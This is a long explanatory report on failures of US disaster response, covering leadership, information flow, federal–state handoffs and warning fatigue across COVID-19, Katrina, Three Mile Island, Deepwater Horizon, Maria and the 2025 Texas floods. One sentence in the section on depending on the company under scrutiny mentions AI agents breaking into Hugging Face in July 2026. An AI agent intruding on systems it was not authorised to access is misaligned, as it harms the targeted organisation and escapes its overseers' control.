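Before COVID-19, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) learned that it could be put in charge of a response without having the power to run it. In August 2019 it held Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise simulating the spread of a deadly new strain of influenza across the country. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, twelve states and 87 hospitals took part. Federal plans put HHS in charge of such a response, with FEMA coordinating support.

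According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), a 2016 presidential directive allowed a department such as HHS to lead the response to an unusual threat. But the directive gave the department no way to assign work to other agencies or pay them for it, which FEMA can do in a Stafford Act disaster. HHS could ask Congress for more money, but it could take two months or longer to arrive.

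Participants also disagreed about whether HHS led the whole federal response or only the medical part. A 2003 directive, still in force, made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating the response to domestic emergencies, so some officials could not tell whether HHS or FEMA would give them their tasks. Both agencies sent briefings to the White House, so people were unsure whose were official.

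HHS had an obvious interest in concluding that it needed more money and authority, but officials from other agencies were confused too, and the department's account of what it could legally do does not depend on anyone's opinion. HHS's reviewers recommended writing down how the department would lead, direct and pay for a response to a public health emergency. The report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case.

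The lead then changed hands twice in less than two months. HHS led through a White House task force from 29 January, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). Vice President Mike Pence took over on 26 February, and FEMA on 19 March. On 13 March, the day President Trump declared a nationwide emergency, FEMA and HHS had issued a plan that still named HHS as the lead agency. Horn and Lindsay, in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, called FEMA's takeover the first known instance of the agency leading the response to a public health incident.

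The change dealt with the main weakness found in the Crimson Contagion exercise. Under the emergency declaration, FEMA could spend from the Disaster Relief Fund and assign work to other agencies. The exercise's reviewers had thought a nationwide declaration unlikely, because each state's governor normally has to request a declaration.

FEMA (2021) acknowledged, however, that existing plans had not anticipated its leading a pandemic response, and that this made coordination harder. A new Unified Coordination Group, consisting of FEMA's administrator and three senior health officials, made the main operational decisions, but many of the staff working under it did not understand its purpose or when to consult it.

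FEMA reported that coordination improved as the response went on. Its assessment drew on hundreds of interviews and more than 7,000 survey responses, but it did not evaluate other agencies, so it cannot show whether HHS would have done as well with the same money and powers. It does show that FEMA had to learn a new structure during the emergency, and that a decision a few months earlier would have given it time to train.

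### Would a single commander solve it?

Reviewers often recommend putting one person in charge. After Katrina, the Government Accountability Office criticised the "multiple chains of command" in the federal response, as PBS (2006) reported. It wanted one official, reporting directly to the President, to lead the federal response to any catastrophe. The office had made the same recommendation in 1993, as it noted in a statement that VPM published as *Clear and Decisive Leadership* (2006). After the oil spill, Allen made a similar proposal to train a small group of people in advance to serve as national incident commander and to give the post the necessary legal powers.

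A single federal commander with real authority would have prevented the clash between Katrina's two federal leaders. The first revision of the National Response Plan after the hurricane did not grant that authority. Domestic Preparedness noted that the principal federal official still could not give orders to other federal officials, although the public expected the official to have that power.

The 2010 oil spill shows the limits of putting one official in charge. The response had a national commander, and federal law clearly gave the Coast Guard the final decision. Governors and parish presidents resisted anyway, Cabinet members made their own decisions, and BP kept control of the equipment at the well. Congress could give one official more power over federal agencies, but that official would still not run a sheriff's department or a governor's National Guard. Appointing someone also would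 not ensure that people knew the plan, and their not knowing it was a large part of the trouble in Louisiana.

There is also a case against putting one person in charge of everything. A large response is a network of organisations, each with legal powers that the others lack. In Katrina, one federal officer could commit disaster money, the governors commanded their own Guard troops, and the police answered to the city. Donahue and Tuohy argued that command does not have to be "unitary, rigid, or static", but that agencies working together need common rules. On this view, the important step is to agree on who makes each decision, whom that person must consult, and who settles disagreements. Before a spill, for instance, the Coast Guard and the parishes could agree that the federal coordinator allocates boom, that parishes may propose sites, and that a named official will rule on any appeal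 within six hours.

Rescue flights after Katrina offer some support for this approach. The Coast Guard and the Louisiana National Guard ran separate air operations, and Captain Bruce Jones of the Coast Guard told the House committee that this divided the work effectively. But the rescue agencies had not coordinated where to take people, and some of those rescued spent days on high ground without food or water. Someone needed to be responsible for people after they left the helicopters, even if separate commands did the flying.

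Some tasks do need one controller. More than 120 aircraft flew over the Gulf during the oil spill, and several came close to accidents in the early weeks. The Coast Guard and the military then set up a single centre to control the airspace. Aircraft sharing airspace need instructions that don't conflict, but the centre could provide these without authority over containment boom, beaches or BP.

Agreements of this kind also fail if the people who can overrule them have not accepted them. The spill plans gave states a role and set out who would decide on dispersants, but governors rejected the plans their own staff had signed, and Cabinet members took over the dispersant decisions once they became controversial. Elected leaders and agency heads therefore need to take part in the exercises themselves, since they are most likely to change the arrangements under pressure.

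Partners who have to agree also need a way to break a deadlock. After Katrina, the federal and state coordinators in Louisiana did not set joint priorities until 11 September, thirteen days after landfall. In an oil spill, the federal coordinator decides when members of the unified command disagree. Nobody has that authority in a Stafford Act disaster, so the governor and FEMA would have to agree in advance on how to resolve a dispute and how long to let it continue.

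## Why does vital information not reach the people deciding?

Even a commander with clear authority can fail for lack of information. If a tank at a chemical plant begins to leak, a sensor has to detect the gas, an engineer has to work out what the reading means, and someone has to tell the county's emergency manager. The manager then has to believe the message and order an evacuation. The response therefore depends on five steps: sensing, interpreting, reporting, believing and acting.

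After Hurricane Katrina, people on the ground reported seeing the levees break, but their reports stalled or officials in Washington did not believe them. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread their own instruments. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, nobody measured the flow of oil directly for almost six weeks. Late or missing messages also hampered air defence on 11 September 2001 and grid operators in the 2003 blackout.

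### A broken levee and a reassuring report

*Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, reconstructs what federal officials could have known on Monday 29 August 2005, the day of landfall. It concentrates on the Homeland Security Operations Center, the Washington office that gathered reports for the department's leaders and the White House. Officials most needed to know whether the levees had broken, because water stops spilling over an intact levee when the storm surge falls but keeps pouring through a breach.

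| Central time | Report | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service's New Orleans office reports a breach at the Industrial Canal | The operations center apparently never obtained it, though the service's parent agency had a desk there |
| 10:13 a.m. | White House homeland security staff write that a levee has reportedly broken, flooding the Ninth Ward | It circulates in the White House but apparently does not go to the center |
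| 10:51 a.m. | A FEMA email relays news of a 20-foot breach at the 17th Street Canal | It reaches a senior FEMA official, who apparently does not forward it to the center |
| 12:51 p.m. | The Coast Guard reports a breach | The center receives it |
| 4:00 p.m. | The Weather Service's regional headquarters describes two breaches | The center receives it, but its leaders do not notice |
| 5:00 p.m. | The center writes that "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached" | The report goes to the White House and to Chertoff, the Homeland Security Secretary |
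| 9:30 p.m. | The center relays a FEMA official's view from the air: a quarter-mile breach, with at least two-thirds of the city under water | It goes out by email, and few senior officials recall reading it |
| 5:00 a.m. Tuesday | The center's next situation report describes the breaches | Most senior officials learn of the flooding |

The first report may have come earlier. According to Facing South's *Katrina* (2006), which cites Senate documents, the city's disaster chief told Washington officials by phone at 7:30 a.m. that the storm had breached the levee system.

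Accounts differ on when the White House knew of the breach. Its staff had written about a breach by mid-morning, and Brown, FEMA's director, testified that he told the White House that day, according to The Week's *Congress Faults White House's Katrina Response*. According to the House committee's report, as summarised in the Los Angeles Times's *Scathing Katrina Report*, the news reached Washington at midnight. The accounts differ partly because the White House did not immediately believe the reports it received. It had a FEMA official's eyewitness account on Monday evening but did not consider the breach confirmed until the center's Tuesday report arrived 11 hours later.

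The center had no plan for gathering information about Katrina. Its director, Matthew Broderick, did not know that two of the department's own advisers were sending reports from Louisiana. One had written at 9 a.m. that people were trapped in their attics. The reporting schedule also made the twice-daily situation reports out of date. FEMA had to submit its part three hours before publication, and FEMA's staff had to send their material two hours before that, so a 5 p.m. report described conditions at noon or earlier.

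Between situation reports, the center emailed "spot reports" on breaking news, and Monday evening's were accurate. But officials trusted the situation reports more, and many did not read the late emails. The center did not try to check whether the department's leaders had seen the news, and Chertoff, who did not use email, went to bed believing that the levees had held.

Officials from the department told the committee that the reports had conflicted. The committee found only one statement that the levees were intact, from Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, who said on an 11 a.m. video call, "I think we have not breached the levee", and added that this could change. The other reports differed on how bad the flooding was. Broderick was wary of alarming news coverage but was reassured by television pictures of people drinking in the streets of New Orleans.

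Officials also blamed Brown, who did not call Chertoff on Monday because, Brown testified, "It would have wasted my time." His failure to call was serious, but it does not explain why the center missed reports from the Weather Service and the Coast Guard. FEMA also supplied nine of the center's spot reports that day.

The committee had the benefit of hindsight when it picked out the important messages from the many others. Louisiana's own situation report grew from nine pages on the day before landfall to 75 by Wednesday evening, and the state's operations manager said staff had struggled to separate good information from bad. Even so, the 5 p.m. report contradicted almost everything the center had received about the levees. The committee could not establish how much sooner help would have come if Chertoff had known.

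### The light that showed the wrong thing

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened correctly to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

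*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny commission), explains why the plant's operators did not realise their mistake. Fearing that the system held too much water, they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. No gauge showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam, so the operators had to infer it from the pressure and temperature readings together. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the emergency supply running.

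The operators at Three Mile Island had little training for the accident they faced, in which a valve stuck open. In 1977, operators at another plant had made a similar mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then urged the company to issue clear instructions, but none reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Staff from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission arrived within hours and stayed in constant contact with the utility that ran the plant, but they still took about two days to understand how serious the accident was. On the first day, the utility played down the accident despite substantial evidence that it was serious. But the Kemeny commission found no systematic cover-up and thought some official sources were themselves confused.

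Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, had to make decisions while the experts disagreed. On Friday morning, the plant made a planned release of radioactive gas. The NRC's senior managers in Maryland could barely get up-to-date information from the site, and some NRC officials misinterpreted the release and recommended an immediate evacuation. That day Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

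Over the weekend, other NRC officials warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might be about to explode. They were wrong because they had overestimated how much oxygen, which hydrogen needs to burn, was collecting in the bubble. The NRC was then slow to confirm that the bubble would not explode. Local emergency offices took calls from worried residents through Saturday night but had little to tell them. According to the Kemeny commission's account of that Sunday, useful information from the state had almost stopped since Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, had arrived. The governor's office was concentrating on Denton and the other federal experts, and no longer invited the state's emergency director to its briefings.

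Radiation doses outside the plant were so low that the commission expected no detectable increase in cancer. It judged the main health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress. The NRC's mistaken warnings had contributed to that stress.

### How much oil was leaking?

On 23 April 2010, three days after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Coast Guard's Admiral Mary Landry said no oil was leaking from the well or the riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig. Nobody had yet inspected the riser. Over the next day, BP's underwater robots found two leaks in it.

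In a draft paper, *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill traced the estimates that followed.

| Date in 2010 | Barrels of oil a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Official; apparently from BP, without supporting documents |
| 27 April | 5,000–20,000 | John Amos of SkyTruth, from satellite images |
| 28 April | 5,000 | Official; from a government scientist's one-page memo |
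| 1 May | 26,500 | Ian MacDonald of Florida State University, from a Coast Guard map of the slick |
| 13 May | 10,000–50,000 | Three university scientists, from a video of the larger leak |
| 27 May | 12,000–25,000 | Official; from a new government group that included outside scientists |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Official; from the same group |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Official; the group's work combined with new pressure readings |
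| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Official; from accurate pressure gauges in the cap that sealed the well |

The 5,000-barrel figure came from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who assumed that oil and gas were leaving a 40-centimetre opening at 15 centimetres a second. That is about 10,000 barrels a day, and the scientist assumed that half of it was oil. But the memo gave a range of 7 to 30 centimetres a second for the speed, and the top speed would have doubled the estimate. The memo also left out the smaller leak. The scientist called the figure very rough and had sent it to warn officials that 1,000 barrels a day was far too low, but it remained the official estimate for a month.

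The official range of 27 May was also misleading, because it combined the lowest values that different experts thought possible. The government did not publish their highest values, several of which exceeded 50,000 barrels a day. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies*, a peer-reviewed report in 2011 confirmed the August figures, including a total of about 4.9 million barrels. BP had argued that the total was 20 to 50 per cent too high.

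### What the low figures changed

Responders insisted that the low official figures had not limited the clean-up, because they had prepared for a worst case. The documents partly support them, since by 23 April the Coast Guard had a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, and the lower end of that range was close to the true rate. But MIT OpenCourseWare's *Policy Brief* states that the perceived size of the spill determined the resources sent to the well. When the commission's staff wrote their draft, they were still checking the responders' account but had found no proof that the low figures had harmed the clean-up.

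The public never saw the figures behind that planning. NOAA wanted to publish its worst-case models, but the oil spill commission's staff were told that the White House budget office refused. In a joint reply quoted in South Carolina Public Radio's *White House Suppressed Oil Flow Estimates, Federal Commission Reports* (2010), the two agencies said the federal response had "significantly mitigated the impact of the spill", but did not explain why the figures had stayed private. The commission's staff thought the low official estimates had damaged public trust and that publishing the worst case might have created more urgency.

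The low flow figures probably did more harm at the well. *Stopping the Spill*, another draft paper by the commission's staff, describes BP's attempt in early May to lower a steel dome over the larger leak and pipe the oil to a ship. BP predicted that the dome would capture about 85 per cent of the oil, but the ship could process only 15,000 barrels a day, a quarter of the actual flow. Icy crystals of gas and water clogged the dome before it was in place. Government officials thought the high flow had made the crystals form faster, although industry experts had expected the dome to fail anyway.

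Later that month BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. On the first day, a BP engineer told a senior official that this would not work if the flow exceeded 13,000 barrels a day. The official replied that the government was about to publish a minimum estimate of 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day. BP went ahead, and three attempts failed.

BP then concluded that the attempt had probably failed because mud escaped through damaged parts of the well's lining. If so, sealing the well at the top might force oil out through the sea floor, so BP and the government set that option aside and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the flow had been too strong for the mud. A cap stopped the oil on 15 July. A good estimate of the flow in May might have let them cap the well sooner, though engineers would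 still have had to check that the well was intact.

### Depending on the company under scrutiny

At Three Mile Island and the Macondo well, where the Deepwater Horizon had been drilling, the government relied for information on a company whose conduct was in question. The utility ran the control room, and BP controlled the robots and cameras on the sea floor. AI companies similarly hold the records of what their models do, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

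The regulators also had less expertise than the companies. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had at most four or five people in Houston to supervise BP's work on the well. One of them missed more than half of the daily engineering meetings despite working over 80 hours a week. Another employee thought BP and the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked what the agency would do if the government took over, two employees said it would hire a major oil company.

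BP answered questions but did not volunteer information, so officials had to know what to ask for. On 1 May it asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to examine the failed equipment on the well, which would have included measuring the flow. It then cancelled the job, saying it needed to concentrate on the dome. BP may have been short of time and space at the well, but it also faced penalties that could depend on how much oil escaped.

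Outside scientists made better estimates as soon as they had data. On 12 May BP released a 30-second video of the larger leak, and within a day three scientists had calculated flows well above the official one. One of them, Steven Wereley, later joined the government's group. *Deepwater Horizon Release Estimate of Rate by PIV*, a report by several of the group's experts, still depended on video from a hard drive that BP had supplied. Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used computer models to estimate 60,000 to 100,000 barrels a day, two months before the final figure, according to R&D World's *Looking back on the race to estimate oil flow from Deepwater Horizon*.

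The Woods Hole team, with the Coast Guard's help, took the first direct measurement on 31 May, 41 days after the blowout. It used sound waves to measure the speed and volume of the flow and eventually estimated 59,200 barrels a day. Its first results came out on 10 June in cubic metres per second, and the press seems to have overlooked them. The official range did not reach 60,000 barrels a day until 15 June, day 56. That upper figure came from a pressure gauge that Energy Secretary Chu's science team had asked BP to install. The commission's staff later reported that the gauge had probably malfunctioned, so the close match with the Woods Hole estimate may have been partly luck.

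Independent oversight of BP's engineering took about as long to develop. Chu's team first met BP on 12 May, but its members needed to learn about deepwater wells before they could challenge the company's plans. After the top kill failed on 28 May, two officials walked into a closed BP meeting and said they had a right to be there. From 19 June the Coast Guard required BP to submit its containment plans for review. The government also consulted BP's competitors, and in July it delayed a test of the cap by a day because Exxon and Shell raised new risks. A BP executive complained that the scientists had slowed the work, and some government engineers agreed that a few of the scientists' ideas were distractions.

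### Different remedies for different gaps

When data are missing, someone has to install or send an instrument to collect them. At Three Mile Island, that could have been a light showing the valve's actual position. At the Macondo well, the government made BP put two pressure sensors in the cap. They were accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch, while the only sensor on the original equipment could be off by 400. An agency could arrange such measurements in advance and choose an independent team to take them.

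The operators at Three Mile Island already had too many alarms, so more readings would not have helped them. They needed training and a display that put the important signals first. A regulator can hire its own experts or keep outside ones on call, but those experts need time to learn the system before an accident. The regulator can also publish its data so that outsiders can check the official figures, as the commission's staff recommended after the spill.

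When organizations are reluctant to disclose information, the law should require them to. It could require a company to hand over raw data within hours and admit government staff to its technical meetings. Rules for companies would not have covered the White House budget office, so agencies also need a rule on publishing the worst case they are planning for. However, a regulator with only five people on site could make limited use of a right to the data.

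None of these remedies would have been enough in Katrina. Observers had seen the levee breaches and understood what they meant, and many had reported them. The operations center needed someone whose job was to call Chertoff, explain that the 5 p.m. report was wrong, and make sure he understood.

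## Why is help slow to pass from federal to state and local hands?

Officials can know what a town needs and still take days to deliver it. Someone in the disaster area first has to find out what is missing and ask for it. Other officials then rewrite the request for each level of government, approve the spending and settle who will command the people sent. In Hurricane Katrina, requests for troops went through a long chain of offices, and the governor and the President disagreed about who should command them. After Hurricane Maria, food and water reached Puerto Rico but sat there for weeks. In the Texas floods of July 2025, people argued over how long one official took to approve spending.

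### From a parish to the Pentagon

According to *A Failure of Initiative*, if a Louisiana parish wanted army trucks in September 2005, the state had to send the request to FEMA's federal coordinating officer, who passed it to a military officer assigned to the disaster. The request then went to the military's joint task force and on to Northern Command in Colorado, the headquarters for military operations in North America. Northern Command sent it to the office of the Secretary of Defense, which passed it to the Joint Staff. At each stage, staff checked that the request was legal and that the military could meet it. The order then had to travel back down to the troops.

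*Military Operations*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on Katrina, lists six tests that Defense Department staff applied to a mission: whether it was lawful, whether it might involve lethal force, how much it endangered the troops, who would pay, whether it was in the department's interest, and whether it would weaken the military's readiness for its main job. FEMA can normally give another agency a mission assignment, but the Defense Department treated these as requests, arguing that no FEMA official could be in the military chain of command.

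Louisiana had to request help when it could barely use the telephone, and the line to its emergency centre in Baton Rouge was constantly busy. On 30 August, the day after landfall, Defense Department staff were unsure which of FEMA's messages counted as official requests. Northern Command's planners did not learn until Friday 2 September that FEMA needed much more help moving food and water. They believed they could not get more involved until FEMA asked.

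Eventually the Defense Department drafted FEMA's requests itself and sent them to FEMA, which copied them and sent them back, according to testimony by Paul McHale, the assistant secretary for homeland defense.

Paperwork did not always delay help. The first evacuation flight had left by eight on Thursday morning, though FEMA's request for flights from New Orleans to Houston did not reach the Defense Department until that evening. Senate investigators found that eight water rescue teams from California arrived late mainly because it was hard to find a usable runway for large aircraft. Some witnesses had blamed slow approval, but the investigators found that the military had started work on the request on the day of landfall.

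The Defense Department said it did not refuse any of FEMA's requests. FEMA officials said the department turned some down in informal talks, so FEMA never submitted them. The official records can't resolve this disagreement because they include only the requests FEMA submitted.

National Guard troops from other states came through a shorter request process. On 31 August the commander of Louisiana's Guard, General Landreneau, phoned the National Guard Bureau in Washington to ask for 5,000 soldiers. At noon the bureau held a conference call with the Guard commanders of every state. In most cases, states sent troops before completing the paperwork for their mutual aid compact. Between 31 August and 4 September, the Guard's strength in the region rose from about 11,000 to 30,000, while the active-duty force grew from about 2,000 to 11,000. Mississippi's Guard commander said help from other states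 had removed the need for active-duty troops there.

### Who would command the National Guard?

A National Guard unit can serve under its governor at state expense, under its governor at federal expense, or under the President. Once the President takes control of it, federal law generally bars it, like the regular Army, from police work. During Katrina, the governors kept command of the Guard, and the President commanded the active-duty troops.

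Federal officials and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, had discussed whether the President should take over the state's National Guard. On 1 September President Bush decided not to, agreeing with the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the Guard was responding effectively. Bush eventually proposed that General Honoré, who commanded the active-duty troops, also become an officer in the Louisiana Guard. Honoré would have answered to the President for the federal troops and to Blanco for the Guard. Such dual-status commanders later became standard.

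Blanco declined the proposal on 3 September and agreed only that the federal forces should have a single commander. The proposal formally left the governor in control of the Guard, but an officer with two superiors can receive conflicting orders, and a governor might reasonably have expected a career Army general to favour the President's orders.

The same day, Bush ordered more than 7,000 additional active-duty troops to the Gulf Coast. The commander of the 82nd Airborne Division reached New Orleans seven hours after the announcement. A Marine general had troops packed and ready and had expected them to leave on Friday, the day before the order. This suggests that the troops had been waiting for a decision more than for transport. The argument over the Guard need not have delayed that decision, because the President already commanded the active-duty forces.

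The divided command caused trouble once active-duty and Guard troops were both in New Orleans. They searched for survivors under separate commands and with different procedures, and they had no common map grid until a team from Northern Command, which arrived on 3 September, gave them one. Admiral Keating, the head of Northern Command, knew how many Guard troops had arrived but little about what they could do. Officers on the ground found ways to work together. The 82nd Airborne and the Guard divided the city into search sectors, and a Texas Guard unit joined an active-duty brigade to give it troops who could legally enforce the law.

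Putting Honoré in charge of both forces would not have solved every problem, because Northern Command had also lost track of some of its own troops. The President had ordered 7,200 to deploy, but about 8,800 did, many of them because Honoré had personally asked other generals for help. The general commanding the Marines had not planned for one group from the West Coast and struggled to find work for it. The general said that by the end these Marines were "picking up sticks in granny's yard".

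### Water on the island, but not in the towns

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Irma and less than a month after Harvey hit Texas. Maria disabled 95 per cent of the island's cell towers, so FEMA struggled to find out what people needed and where. Every port and airport closed, and traffic through them remained limited for about a week after landfall.

FEMA's after-action report on the 2017 hurricane season (2018) acknowledged that the agency had started short of staff. In August its disaster workforce numbered 10,683, or 86 per cent of its target for the year, and nearly 30 per cent of its workforce was already deployed to smaller disasters. Only 56 per cent of its incident staff were certified for their jobs, against a target of 80 per cent. At the peak of the response in October, according to GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018), 54 per cent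 of staff were working in roles for which they did not hold FEMA's "Qualified" title. These figures probably exaggerate the lack of skill, because FEMA's field interviews found many uncertified people doing their jobs well.

Supplies were short too. FEMA's warehouse in Puerto Rico for Caribbean emergencies had sent out more than 80 per cent of its stock of selected items after Irma, and FEMA had not replenished it when Maria arrived. A barge from the mainland took six or seven days, plus time for loading and unloading.

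FEMA's plans also assumed that FEMA would bring supplies to staging areas and the state or territory would distribute them from there. This worked in Texas, where the National Guard ran the distribution and FEMA could track stocks on the state's software. GAO found that federal and state officials in Texas and Florida had built relationships during earlier exercises and disasters, which helped them make decisions faster.

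Puerto Rico's government could not take over distribution as Texas had. It was $74 billion in debt and had cut its spending on emergency management, and the storm then disabled much of its power and communications. FEMA should have expected this, because a report on a 2011 exercise had predicted that the territory would need extensive federal help to move supplies, including to the distribution points. FEMA took on more of the work but could not hire enough truck drivers, partly because most local contractors were disaster survivors too.

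FEMA also had trouble keeping track of what it sent. When Maria struck, 81 per cent of the staff trained on its tracking system were already committed to Texas or Florida. Many containers arrived labelled only "disaster supplies", so staff had to open them to see what was inside.

DHS OIG's *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (2020) measured the delays. FEMA lost track of 4,462 shipments to Puerto Rico, about 38 per cent of the total, carrying supplies worth an estimated $257 million. Nearly all of them contained food or water. Shipments that auditors could follow to the territory's staging areas or distribution points took an average of 69 days:

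| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| From the mainland to Puerto Rico | 13 days |
| In FEMA's custody on the island | 48 days |
| From FEMA to the territory's sites | 7.5 days |

FEMA needed trucks, drivers, records and someone ready to receive the supplies, so faster approval in Washington would have done little to shorten those 48 days. It shipped about 97 million litres of water between September 2017 and April 2018, but auditors could trace only 36 million to the territory's sites.

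FEMA lost track of more shipments than it actually lost. After searching its containers, it reported only 19 missing, with contents worth $303,000. The audit covered shipments over many months, so the 69-day average probably includes supplies that arrived after the worst shortages had passed. But early deliveries were slow too. Municipalities told the auditors that FEMA's first food and water took an average of ten days to reach survivors, and only 8 of 30 said the first delivery contained enough water.

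In its *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report* (2025), a reply to press criticism, FEMA conceded that distribution had been difficult but said that "the supplies did not run out." Even if that is true, towns could have gone short while water sat in containers elsewhere on the island.

### Waiting for approval in Texas

Federal spending on this scale also creates a lot of work for the people who approve it. Between late August and November 2017, FEMA committed more than $3 billion through contracts for the three hurricanes, compared with an average of $1.3 billion in a full year. Many contracts worth over $500,000 needed extra review, which strained the agency's contracting staff.

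In June 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem set a much lower threshold, requiring her personal approval for contracts and grants above $100,000. Floods struck the Texas Hill Country on 4 July. CNN reported that month, citing unnamed officials, that the rule had stopped FEMA from positioning search and rescue teams nearby, and that Noem did not authorise their deployment until 7 July, more than 72 hours after the flooding began. The department replied that it had first used other search and rescue teams of its own and had brought in FEMA as needed.

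The New York Times reported that contracts for FEMA's call centres had also lapsed on 5 July and that Noem did not renew them for five days. According to the documents it cited, FEMA answered about 36 per cent of calls on 6 July and 16 per cent the next day. Noem called the report false. Most of the victims died in the first hours of the flood, so an earlier signature would probably have saved few lives, but it could have sped up the search for the missing and helped survivors apply for aid. The call figures are stronger evidence than accounts of why a team left late, because they do not rely on anyone's memory.

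### What a slow handoff protects

Waiting for a governor to ask for help leaves decisions about police and soldiers to officials whom the state's voters can remove, and keeps people who know the area in command. *A Failure of Initiative* calls local control the most important limit on the military's role in disasters, and notes that the Defense Department lacks detailed knowledge of local conditions. The National Guard has units in about 3,200 communities and trains regularly with state and local responders. Because governors kept command of the Guard during Katrina, its troops could also help the New Orleans police enforce the law.

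Checks on spending protect public money. In its hurry to supply Puerto Rico, FEMA did not use its GPS trackers, let its transport contractor break the seals on containers, and did not insist on proof of delivery. DHS OIG found that transport contracts overran by about $179 million, and it questioned at least $50 million of the costs. These controls would also have sped up the response, because officials with working trackers could have found the water and sent it where people needed it.

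There is also a case for making states handle smaller disasters alone. If the federal government steps in every time, states have less reason to prepare, and FEMA's staff may be busy elsewhere when a catastrophe comes, as many of them were in August 2017.

The argument for waiting for a local request is weakest when the local government can no longer function. A mayor without a working phone cannot ask for help, and withholding water until the mayor asks does not protect the town's right to govern itself. A better test for each step is whether the person responsible could have a good reason to refuse the help or redirect it.

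| Step | What it protects | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| A governor agrees to the terms for federal troops | Self-government | Settle the terms before the hurricane season |
| Local officials choose where supplies go | Local knowledge | List hospitals, shelters and other priority sites in advance |
| Lawyers check a military mission | Limits on the use of soldiers at home | Clear common missions, such as rescue flights, beforehand |
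| Reviewers check a large contract | Public money | Agree prices and suppliers before a disaster |
| FEMA copies out a request that the Pentagon wrote | Nothing | Let one form serve both agencies |
| Staff open containers to find out what they hold | Nothing | Label the containers |

By this test, Blanco's right to refuse the President's proposal was worth protecting. But negotiating five days after landfall did not help protect it, because she and the President could have settled the question before the storm. The Texas rule is harder to classify. A cabinet secretary may have good reason to examine a new contract, but there was little to gain from letting call centre contracts lapse during a flood.

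### FEMA's capacity in 2026

FEMA now has fewer people to carry out these handoffs. In August 2026 GAO warned that FEMA had "critically low staffing" and was at risk of failure (Frank, 2026, *GAO: FEMA faces 'critically low staffing' after Trump cuts*). GAO also found that FEMA had cut staff without considering the effect on future disaster response and had no strategic plan for deciding how many people it needed (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*).

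In September a federal judge ruled that the administration's plan to halve FEMA's workforce violated protections Congress had given the agency, according to Williams (2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). The same month, Brown (2026) described the agency as rebuilding but said states were unsure what support they could count on (*FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*).

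The administration also wants states to handle most disasters without federal help. According to an analysis covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*, the FEMA Review Council's proposals would limit survivors' access to aid and shift the burden to state and local agencies.

Part of this idea is older than the current administration. After Hurricane Maria, FEMA recommended that states manage smaller disasters with fewer federal staff, so that it could keep more people ready for catastrophes. But FEMA wanted federal funding to continue, whereas states now have to plan for less federal money as well as fewer federal staff.

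If states build up their own staff and stockpiles, responding to ordinary storms will take fewer handoffs. But a state that could not distribute supplies after a catastrophe would still depend on FEMA to do it. In 2017 FEMA covered part of its staff shortage by borrowing 4,063 employees from other federal agencies, mostly for work that needed little training.

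## Do people and officials stop heeding warnings?

A flooded town needs far less outside help if its residents leave before the water arrives. When they stay, officials and journalists often blame warning fatigue, a reduced response to warnings after many warnings or false alarms. The term covers four kinds of behaviour, which can all occur in one county beside a river that floods suddenly:

- Residents receive an alert and ignore it because the last five came to nothing.
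- Residents never see the alert because they have switched off emergency messages on their phones.
- The emergency manager reads a forecast that looks like many harmless earlier ones, and goes to bed.
- The emergency manager thinks a flood is likely but delays the evacuation order for fear of another false alarm.

Sending fewer irrelevant alerts might persuade residents to leave their phones on, but it would not wake the manager. Most of the research is about residents who ignore alerts. Much of it covers tornadoes, because the National Weather Service records whether a tornado followed each warning.

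### Do false alarms cost lives?

The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. If forecasters issue 100 tornado warnings and tornadoes follow 25 of them, the ratio is 75 per cent, which is about the US average.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado). They used a regression to estimate the ratio's effect while holding other factors, such as a tornado's strength, constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more.

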